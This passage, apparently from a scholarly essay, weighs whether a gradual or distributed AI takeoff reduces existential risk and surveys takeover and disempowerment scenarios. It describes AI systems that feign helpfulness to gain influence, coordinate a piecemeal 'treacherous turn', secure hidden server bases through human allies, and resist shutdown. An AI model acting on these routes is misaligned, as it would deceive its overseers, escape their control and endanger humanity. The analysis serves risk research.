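Catastrophe happens only if all four survival stories fail. To estimate its probability, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. They offer these figures as illustrations, but argue that it takes unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to make the risk negligible. For instance, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance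 must think that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75% of the time if both plateaus failed to keep the risk below 5%.

A slow takeoff does not fit any of the four stories. It isn't a technical plateau, because AI still becomes extremely powerful in the end. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that there would be no technical plateau even if relatively weak AI systems took hundreds of years to drive humanity to extinction, since the systems would have proved powerful enough to do so.

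Their answer depends on a time frame of a few thousand years. Many sceptics are thinking about the next few decades, when a slow takeoff might amount to a plateau. A constant risk of 0.01% a year, again an invented figure, adds up to about 1% over a century and 26% over three thousand years. A sceptic may therefore be right that AI poses little risk this century, but this does not show that the overall risk is low.

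A slow takeoff could still help indirectly by making one of the four survival stories more likely. It might give people time to agree on a ban, solve alignment or improve oversight. But Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, argue that a slower transition could make a ban less likely. If AI displaces workers rapidly, they may see themselves as victims of a shared crisis and unite across borders to demand a ban. If it displaces them gradually, some find new jobs, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and many blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest would produce a lasting ban, since past labour protests have mostly just delayed automation. They add that rapid automation might make AI harder to remove from the economy. They are unsure which effect is stronger, so it is unclear whether a slower takeoff would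 make a ban more or less likely.

Distribution was harder to classify. Cappelen and colleagues at first treated a world of many misaligned AI systems in stable conflict as an extreme case of oversight. Dung objected that such a world need not involve any oversight. Humanity might survive because no single system could destroy it and the systems did not coordinate well enough to do so together. Similarly, he argued, no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe because each person is too weak to do it alone and it is hard to organize a large group of people who want to. In the ideal case, he thought, people might be as safe as if AI had never become powerful.

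In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept such outcomes as a fifth survival story. With even odds at every stage, a fifth story would halve the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But its odds have to apply to a world in which the other four stories have failed, where AI systems are extremely powerful, misaligned and beyond human oversight. It is therefore not enough to show that competition usually keeps companies honest when people are in charge.

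Dung concludes from the omission that listing ways to survive tends to overestimate the risk, since some may be left out, and that listing routes to catastrophe tends to underestimate it for the same reason. He recommends using both methods to get an upper and a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive, so the overestimate is probably not very large. People who expect a catastrophe have to explain how it would happen, and people who expect survival have to explain what would prevent it, because neither view is the default.

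### Popular arguments against the risk

Sceptics also make arguments that do not depend on takeoff speed. Swoboda and colleagues collected arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs, and rewrote three of them as premises and conclusions. They concluded that all three raise important points but that none gives a compelling reason to dismiss existential risk from AI.

The first argument is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and treating people unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. They note, for example, that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. The argument is also about how people should spend their attention, so the risk could still be large even if the distraction were real.

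The second argument is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor judgement. Its supporters conclude that we should address those failings and that there is little need to study scenarios involving superintelligence or a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision about AI counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help us decide what to do. People may also need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Some supporters expect AI to cause a disaster as existing problems gradually get worse. If such a disaster could become existential, they would have to reject premise 1 or premise 2, even though they are sceptical about superintelligence.

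The third argument comes closest to the claim that a slow takeoff is safe. People would have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence could destroy humanity. They could decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker recommended the first option, advising people who fear a doomsday computer, "don't build one."

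Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists offer little protection, because it could persuade people to help it, break into computer networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They have more hope that people could decide not to build it, but that requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to stop it. They doubt that companies would do so, noting that no leading AI laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, called for in 2023. The labs' response to that call is weak evidence of how companies would behave if the danger were clearer.

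Their criticism of the later checkpoints is also less convincing if the takeoff is slow and distributed. They imagine a superintelligence outwitting human defenders, but if capability is spread widely, the defenders may have AI systems almost as capable as the attacker. But this shows only that people would have opportunities to intervene. To conclude that the risk is low, a sceptic also needs reason to think that people would use them well.

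### Two premises that could repair the inference

A sceptic can drop premises 1 and 2 and defend the conclusion in another way. If no system will quickly dominate the world, there are two main reasons to think that existential risk might still be low. Each takes the form of a linking premise, an extra claim that connects the absence of quick domination to a low level of existential risk:

- **Slowness allows correction.** If the takeoff is slow, people will notice dangerous developments and correct them before the damage becomes permanent.
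- **Distribution provides checks.** If capability is spread among many systems, developers and states, they will prevent one another from causing an existential catastrophe.

Neither premise has to be certain. Each is a reason to think that P(*X* | not-*F*) is small, and the sceptic's conclusion is only as strong as that reason. The premises also apply to different futures. If one company leads a takeoff that lasts thirty years, people have time to correct mistakes, but few rivals may be able to restrain the company. A six-month takeoff involving a hundred companies leaves plenty of rivals but little time to correct mistakes.

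## How AI systems could take control without a sudden jump

People could lose control to many evenly matched AI systems, not only to one that rises quickly above the rest. Sceptics who say that a takeover requires such a rise assume that one system must beat the others before it can rule over people. But if people lose control to many matched systems, the gap that matters is the one between AI systems and humans, as the newsletter summary posted with Adamczewski's essay noted.

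Suppose ten developers have equally capable AI systems. Each developer's systems do 9% of the world's research, production and military defence, and people do the remaining 10%. No single developer's systems have a decisive strategic advantage, since everyone else together has about ten times their capacity. Yet the ten developers' systems together do nine times as much as people. If most of these systems stopped following instructions, people would have to regain control with about a tenth of the world's capacity to invent, build and fight.

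The world could reach this point without a jump. If people still did 90% of the work thirty years earlier, AI output would have needed to grow only about 16% a year faster than human output in the meantime.

Even when there is a large gap between AI systems and humans, people still decide what happens as long as the systems do what people want. But if the systems turn out to be misaligned, people can no longer take back the work they have delegated. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, Christiano imagined people delegating all their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together could stop them from reversing the change, because almost everyone acting in the world would be an AI system that did not want it reversed.

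### Losing control of systems that people rely on

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described how such a world might go wrong. He expected companies and governments to use AI widely before any catastrophe, which he thought would probably not involve a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He told two stories about what might follow if nobody had worked out how to make AI systems try to do what people intend.

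In one story, AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, which often differs from what they care about. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because nobody can quickly check the result. Machine learning makes this difference in difficulty larger, since it can try huge numbers of strategies for any goal that can be scored. In this story, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors become richer on paper, while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

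For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures also becomes too complex for humans, so AI systems do it, and they too aim at something measurable. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they may never come to agree on it, partly because they really are getting richer. Any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. This scenario resembles gradual disempowerment, since no AI system has to plan a takeover.

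In Christiano's other story, some AI systems do seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well because doing so gets it more. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful, seeming helpful becomes the best way to gain power. Such systems earn money, give sensible advice and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly; for instance, an automated company might disappear with the money. People deal with these failures one at a time.

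In Christiano's scenario, society comes to rely on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He expected this collapse to come during a war, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness. A few automated systems malfunction and make the crisis worse, which causes others to malfunction. Systems that seek influence then have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from cooperating. The change may instead be quiet. Military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, as do the forces they would use to respond.

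A review posted with the essay describes this second story as a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal, in many systems across society. The collapse might take only days, even if the takeoff before it took decades. A takeover can therefore be sudden when AI capability has grown smoothly.

Christiano still expected faster progress to make both problems worse, and he thought that in a fast enough takeoff they would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He also said he did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Training modifies systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have them.

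Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists have learned about agents, who are people paid to act for others. An agent who knows or does things the client cannot see may do the job badly or earn more than necessary. Hanson expected these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose a client's affairs produce 100 and the client loses 10 through the agents. If better agents double both figures, the client's share rises from 90 to 180. With output at 200, the client would be worse off than before only if the losses exceeded 110. Christiano's stories require losses to grow in something like this way across the whole of society, and Hanson knew of no research to support that. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in them are modest. Hanson suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch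 choosing advisers would do better with more capable ones.

In 1483, however, Richard, Duke of Gloucester, took the English crown for himself while governing on behalf of his twelve-year-old nephew, Edward V. One case does not show that child rulers lose power to their advisers more often than adult rulers do. But economists' standard models leave out this kind of failure, because they assume that somebody will enforce the contract. In Christiano's second story, the police and the army that would have to enforce it are increasingly automated.

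The models also rarely include agents who are more intelligent than their clients. Davidson helped write a response to Hanson, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, which treats the models as a useful test of Christiano's stories only if they capture what matters in those stories. Hanson listed conditions that make agents more troublesome, including hidden actions, results that are hard to judge, and agents who can easily coordinate. Christiano's stories include all three. Hanson gives a good reason to doubt that cleverer agents are generally worse for their clients, but a weaker reason for confidence when clients can neither see what their agents are doing nor dismiss them.

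Hanson also accepted that people might lose economic power to AI systems in another way. If AI systems can own what they earn, they might save and invest until together they control most of the world's capital. He considered this concern well known and distinct from Christiano's. This scenario also does not require one system to get ahead of the others.

### Outnumbered by human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were much more capable than a human. He based the argument on how easily people can copy software. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

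He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. The training computers could then run copies for a total of

10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds,

or roughly 300 million years. That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

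The result depends on uncertain inputs. If running a copy takes ten times as much computing power but training takes no more, the company can run only about 30 million copies. A more recent estimate has fewer but faster copies. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI system could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people. Amodei added that the response time of the physical world might limit the copies.

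Karnofsky's example does include one abrupt change, in which a single company gains hundreds of millions of new workers. But his conclusion depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans, and that total could be the same if it were spread over ten companies. He expected businesses to create most of these systems for profit, and to let them work throughout the economy and perhaps operate robots and weapons.

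Karnofsky thought that AI systems planning a takeover would first seek a secure base, because humans could try to shut down the computers running them. They might recruit human allies who would buy property and rent servers in their own names, or make a company's computers appear to be doing normal work. From such a base they could make money, design weapons and break into other computers. They might also arm themselves well enough to deter an attack on the base, as some small countries do. Until they had a secure base, most of the systems would behave well. He compared this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless uprisings but join quickly when they see a real chance of success.

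The argument is weakest on why AI systems would coordinate. Karnofsky asked readers to assume that people keep building AI systems that cooperate with one another to overthrow humanity, and left the reasons for a later essay. He argued only that such an attempt could succeed, not that AI systems would make one. He accepted that a balance of power among companies and governments was a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but thought it gave little protection if the AI systems sided with one another against humans.

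In the example with ten developers, the rebels have 27% of the world's capacity if three developers' systems rebel, and 63% if seven do. A sceptic can therefore accept Karnofsky's arithmetic but doubt that enough systems would rebel, especially if their goals differ from one another as much as they differ from ours. Karnofsky's argument depends more on whether rival systems would keep one another in check than on how quickly any of them appeared.

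### Power-seeking by many systems

The assumption that AI systems would want power needs its own defence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gave one of the most careful. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.
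2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause very serious damage, on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
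6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

None of these premises is about how fast AI improves, and none requires one system to lead. The only time limit is 2070, which Carlsmith chose so that many readers would live to see whether he was right. He said the main arguments did not depend on the date. The fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all the systems that seek power. Many small seizures of power would therefore satisfy it.

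Carlsmith disagreed with people who thought the case for existential risk from AI depended on a dramatic takeoff. He separated five things that writers often conflate: a fast takeoff, a break with earlier trends, a takeoff that leaves one group far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. Any of these could make the danger worse, but he thought serious risks could arise without them. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have little power over what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world.

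To show why people might deploy systems they don't fully trust, Carlsmith imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees don't care about being helpful, but they will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. At first they work safely inside a laboratory. Then a pandemic begins, or a rival country uses its own chimpanzees to plan a war, and people have much more to lose by refusing their help. As people use them for more tasks, some chimpanzees find opportunities to take power. In this example, competition increases the danger even though nobody is far ahead.

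He thought the human position would be "tenuous" if two conditions held: nearly all the most capable AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways, and those systems were driving most scientific, technological and economic growth. The ten developers' systems meet the second condition but may not meet the first. If half the developers had aligned their systems, people would have powerful allies.

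Speed affects how probable some of the premises are. In a rapidly changing world, developers find it harder to test how a system will behave in every situation it may meet. When AI improves quickly, people also have less time to respond to early signs of trouble, although they might not use extra time well.

One of the main objections to Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems may not have goals that lead them to seek power. Bales and colleagues discuss the researcher Eric Drexler's view that people can and should build advanced AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own. They also point out that power needs to be useful for the goals AI systems will actually have, which may be unlike most imaginable goals. Carlsmith replied to the first point that developers will want systems that can plan because they are very useful, and that training a system to do complex tasks might produce planning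 unintentionally. His reply suggests that some systems will likely have goals, but it does not show that nearly all the most capable ones will have dangerous goals.

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of the six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and estimated the overall risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. Both estimates are consistent with thinking that the catastrophe probably won't happen by then. But anyone who concludes that the risk is negligible needs to show which premise is so improbable, and gradual AI development does not by itself make any of them false.

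### Waiting for a favourable day

Even writers who expect a very rapid rise do not always rest their case on a single system. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's main story follows one AI system, but they remark that they could have written about thousands of superhuman systems around the world, waiting until they calculated that a change of strategy would succeed militarily. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, quotes this remark and a passage from the book's online material where Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one dominant AI system will emerge. The defence also reports that the system in the main story cannot improve itself very much until after humans have lost power, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted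 to show that their argument did not require such self-improvement.

Waiting makes sense for the reason Karnofsky gave in his comparison with revolutions. A system that rebels alone will probably fail and will alert people to the danger, while a thousand that rebel together might succeed. But the need to act together also makes such a plan difficult. Each system has to believe that enough others will act on the same day, and they have to agree on this without their developers noticing. Any system that would do better under human rule has a reason to expose the plan. The remark about thousands of systems does not explain how they would overcome these problems. Christiano's second story depends less on secret agreement, because a war or cyberattack would show every system at once that it was time to act.

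### How a gradual takeoff could still produce one winner

Christiano, Karnofsky and Carlsmith show how people might lose control to many AI systems. A critic of the sceptics' premise could also argue that competitors would not stay evenly matched for long, even in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2019, then changed his mind about an important part of it and published a corrected restatement, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.

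He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that for much of history a country with technology thirty years ahead of its rivals' could not have conquered the world, but that since industrialization it might have. With faster progress, he reasoned, the necessary lead should shrink proportionally, to between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common between technology companies today.

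The underlying mathematics is simple. Suppose that the capability of AI doubles every *D* months, and that a rival follows the same path as the leader but six months later. The rival is 6/*D* doublings behind, so the leader is

2<sup>6/*D*</sup>

times as capable. With a doubling time of 24 months, a six-month lead makes the leader only about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. With a doubling time of one month, the factor is 64. Progress can be perfectly smooth throughout.

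The formula assumes that the rival stays six months behind while progress accelerates. Kokotajlo later decided that this assumption was his mistake, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

He explained this with two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to projects that keep all their discoveries secret. If the leading project instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research that its rivals can also use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds becomes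 much shorter.

The table's middle column shows the case where the rival stays six months behind. In the last column, the leader starts six months ahead, but public research then increases both projects' capability at the same rate, so the leader remains 1.2 times as capable as the rival.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage if the lead stays at six months | Length of the lead if the advantage stays at 1.2 times |
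|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | about a week |

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. In a discussion of the review, he added that correcting it led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely the more evenly research is distributed. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such an advantage. Projects might also find secrets easier to keep, because spies and leaks may not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

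His original assumption about thirty-year leads is also open to question. Modern weapons depend on fuel, spare parts and trade, so a country with a large technical lead may still be vulnerable if its rivals control its supplies.

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano accepted that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo thought that a company might gain control of the American government through lobbying and political campaigns rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had gained control of the company. By 2021, however, the catastrophe he considered most plausible was something like Christiano's second story, in which powerful AI systems join together against humans.

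### How hard a takeover would be

Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks many accounts of AI takeover underestimate how difficult it would be. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, argues that the book is about a misaligned superintelligence that can take over the world, so if anyone builds one, it will do so. Collier answered that this settles the matter by definition. A system might be misaligned and far more capable than human experts, yet still be unable to take over.

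Collier's main reason is that something other than intelligence may limit a takeover. For example, many stories about AI catastrophe involve new biological technology. Designing an organism on a computer might fail because the necessary data do not exist or the simulation is not accurate enough. The biologists she consulted doubted that anyone could do what these stories describe without many rounds of experiments, which take a long time to set up. She suspected that persuasion and prediction have similar limits.

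Collier also objected to the idea that an AI system can take over the world once it reaches some fixed level of intelligence, because success depends on the opposition too. She expected a wide range of ability in which AI systems would outperform human experts but could not defeat humanity on their own. What happened in that range would depend on how people responded, including people with AI systems of their own. Carlsmith similarly expected a world with very advanced AI to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and resisting dangerous systems, partly because people would use other AI systems for defence.

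This is a serious objection to any scenario where a new system breaks out of a laboratory and conquers the world within months. It is weaker against a takeover by systems that people have already put in charge of laboratories, factories and weapons. Such systems would not have to build a secret factory or experiment in hiding for years, because their ordinary work would give them the equipment and the data. In the case of the ten developers, people remove many of the practical obstacles themselves, but they do so over many years, and at each stage they could keep more of the work and the weapons under their own control.

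Collier rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that everyone will die, but says she would agree that the chance is unacceptably high.

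## Existential catastrophes in which no AI system seizes power

A sceptic might accept that many AI systems could take control together and still defend premise 1, that an AI existential catastrophe requires an AI takeover. That premise is false if humanity could permanently lose most of its potential while AI systems did what their owners asked, or at least while none of them tried to gain power. Christiano's 2019 story about institutions that pursue whatever they can measure describes one way this could happen. Other ways include economic displacement, social collapse, dictatorship, war and terrorism.

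### Bangs and whimpers

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop far beyond their present condition. In a "shriek", a much more advanced civilization arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

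Bostrom's main example of a whimper is competition that rewards growth above everything else. If groups of colonists race to settle space, those that spend all their resources on sending out more colonists spread fastest. Suppose two groups start at the same size, but one grows by 3% a year and the other by only 1.5%, because it keeps some resources for other purposes. After 500 years, the slower group makes up less than a thousandth of the total, even if nobody wanted this result. Bostrom thought such a process might take a very long time but could still matter now, because early decisions may start something that nobody can later stop.

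The same paper also describes sudden jumps, including one in which a computer copy of a human mind improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else. The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is therefore as old as Bostrom's argument from a sudden jump, and twelve years older than the full version of that argument in *Superintelligence*. People worried about AI did not invent it in response to critics of that argument. But a whimper begins only once a far more advanced civilization exists, so it does not explain how ordinary companies and governments might lead people into a slow catastrophe.

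### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These institutions also need people's work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more.

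In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for more than a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what companies produce.

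Companies would have strong reasons to replace people with AI, because a firm that has a person check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Workers may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in this process and collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

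One objection is that economies have absorbed many labour-saving inventions, and most people became richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. This is a good reason to think AI could be different from earlier inventions, but the argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all useful work. If production still depended on a few tasks that only humans could do, those tasks might become very valuable as everything else became cheap.

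People might also stay rich by owning the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Many aristocratic families remained comfortable, however, so the precedent is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become destitute.

People can lose most of their economic influence while growing richer. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of all spending falls from 100% to 2%. People are then twice as rich as before, but AI systems decide the other 98% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Now suppose that the supply of land is fixed and that people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their budgets on it. People can then afford only 2% of the land, which may not be enough to feed them.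 If it is not, they face absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so a custom that ruins the communities that follow it tends to disappear with them. This has limited how harmful an ideology can be and still last. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most ideas, an ideology could spread even if it destroyed the people who believed it. AI could also test huge numbers of messages and find ones people cannot resist before societies learn to recognize the danger.

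Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of an idea that AI helps to spread. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers reported on them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the text that later AI systems learn from. A few lines of instruction were enough to make another company's model, Llama 3.1, behave similarly. The harm was small, and Sydney spread mainly because people found it fascinating. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing, but it does not show that such patterns can thrive without a human audience.

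Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government with AI police and soldiers would also have less reason to worry that its forces would refuse orders. Norway remained a democracy after it became a major oil producer, so a government that can do without its citizens' taxes can remain accountable to them. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the country, and a highly automated state might not.

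### How one loss leads to others

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another moves the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens whose taxes used to fund the state would then depend on it for their living, and the state would no longer need them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI by controlling what they may read, it gains power over how they judge the state. Giving voters more direct control reduces that danger but makes it easier to change policy by manipulating voters.

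Influence can also spread harm from one institution to another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, then use favourable laws to earn more money. None of this requires an AI system to have a plan, and making each system follow its instructions would not be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be irreversible because people would need the influence they had lost in order to win it back. Strikes do little when employers do not need workers, and boycotts do little when consumers account for a tiny share of spending. AI police might predict a protest and stop it before it grew. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind countries that did not. They think the process could end in extinction, since human life requires much land, energy and other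 resources.

They still believe people can intervene now. Governments could require humans to make important decisions, tax AI revenue to support human work, or restrict what AI systems may own. Each measure would give up some of AI's economic benefits, so companies would have a reason to evade it and countries a reason not to adopt it.

It is less clear that every version of this future would be an existential catastrophe. Adamczewski had already raised this doubt about Christiano's gradual story. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a prosperous humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential if it could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Yet institutions might keep treating people well after people stopped controlling them, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that a mostly AI-made culture is not obviously bad in itself. Permanent destitution would clearly be an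 existential catastrophe, but a comfortable life without influence would be one only if the world's resources went to things of little value, or if self-government is a large part of what humanity stands to lose.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, grants that gradual scenarios describe real risks across society but objects that the people in them lose control with little resistance. He argues that these scenarios leave out social causes that could change the course of events, including protest, political conflict, differences between countries, and the ways people interpret what is happening to them.

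English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, as did farm workers in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI use, and other opponents have tried to corrupt AI training data. Jedlička expects more resistance as AI spreads, partly because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be good at organizing. Groups whose income depends on AI would probably defend it, so he expects conflict within countries as well as between them.

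Jedlička adds that people may act before AI becomes capable of replacing them. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The expectation of overwhelming AI could instead prevent it, by provoking a ban or an uprising. He calls a break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity". He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and are already adopting AI in different ways. For example, the EU's protections for workers might absorb some of the shock.

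Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons why resistance might fail, such as competition between states, corporate influence over public opinion, and automated policing. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention, and he is right that they say much more about pressures to adopt AI than about opposition to it. But his historical cases do not show that resistance works. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment. His critique is a reason to think this less likely, though he does not estimate how much less.

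A general strike can stop a country that needs its workers, but not once AI does their jobs. A slower takeoff would give unions and voters longer to act while they still had this leverage, although Sterri and Skjelbred argue that gradual job losses divide workers, which suggests that they might not use it. Spreading AI among many firms and states probably makes gradual disempowerment more likely, because each fears losing to a rival that replaces people faster. A single dominant government would not face that pressure, but it might replace people anyway.

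### Small disruptions that add up

Gradual disempowerment could become permanent because institutions work well without people, but a slow catastrophe could also happen because institutions stop working. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its potential, from "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

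Her main scenario is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made people unsure what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack larger networks, while small laboratories use AI to develop dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

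In a scenario Kasirzadeh describes, an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI faults that had seemed minor disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Many different systems each damage a few parts of society, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile, whereas in the decisive scenarios Kasirzadeh compares with this one, a single superintelligence affects almost every part.

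In an invented example, society starts with a resilience score of 100, each disruption removes ten points, and repairs restore six points a year. If there is one disruption every two years, society recovers fully between them. If there is one every year, it loses a net four points a year and falls to 50 after about twelve and a half years. A cyberattack that removes 60 points would then destroy the society, though a society at 100 would have survived it, badly damaged.

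Jedlička criticizes both gradual accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. This criticism is a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and says nobody yet knows at what point corrective responses would fail. But her scenario includes no successful responses. By Jedlička's reasoning, alarmed people in the example would speed up the repairs. If they restored ten points a year instead of six, the decline would stop.

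Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why survivors could never rebuild. The claim that a collapse would be permanent is the least supported step in the accumulative scenario. Bostrom suggested that survivors might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations have used up much of the coal, oil and minerals that a simple society could easily reach. But he also noted that surviving knowledge might make rebuilding easier, and he thought a permanent collapse much less likely than a sudden extinction.

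Rapid progress makes this kind of catastrophe more likely if disruptions arrive faster than people can repair the damage. Wide distribution does not prevent it, since the disruptions come from many unrelated systems. But it may limit the damage from a fault in one company's software if hospitals, banks and power stations use different systems.

### Seizure of power by a small group of people

A few people could also use obedient AI systems to take control. Bostrom described a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and founds a repressive world government. Better methods for making AI follow orders could help such a group, unless the systems also refused to break the law.

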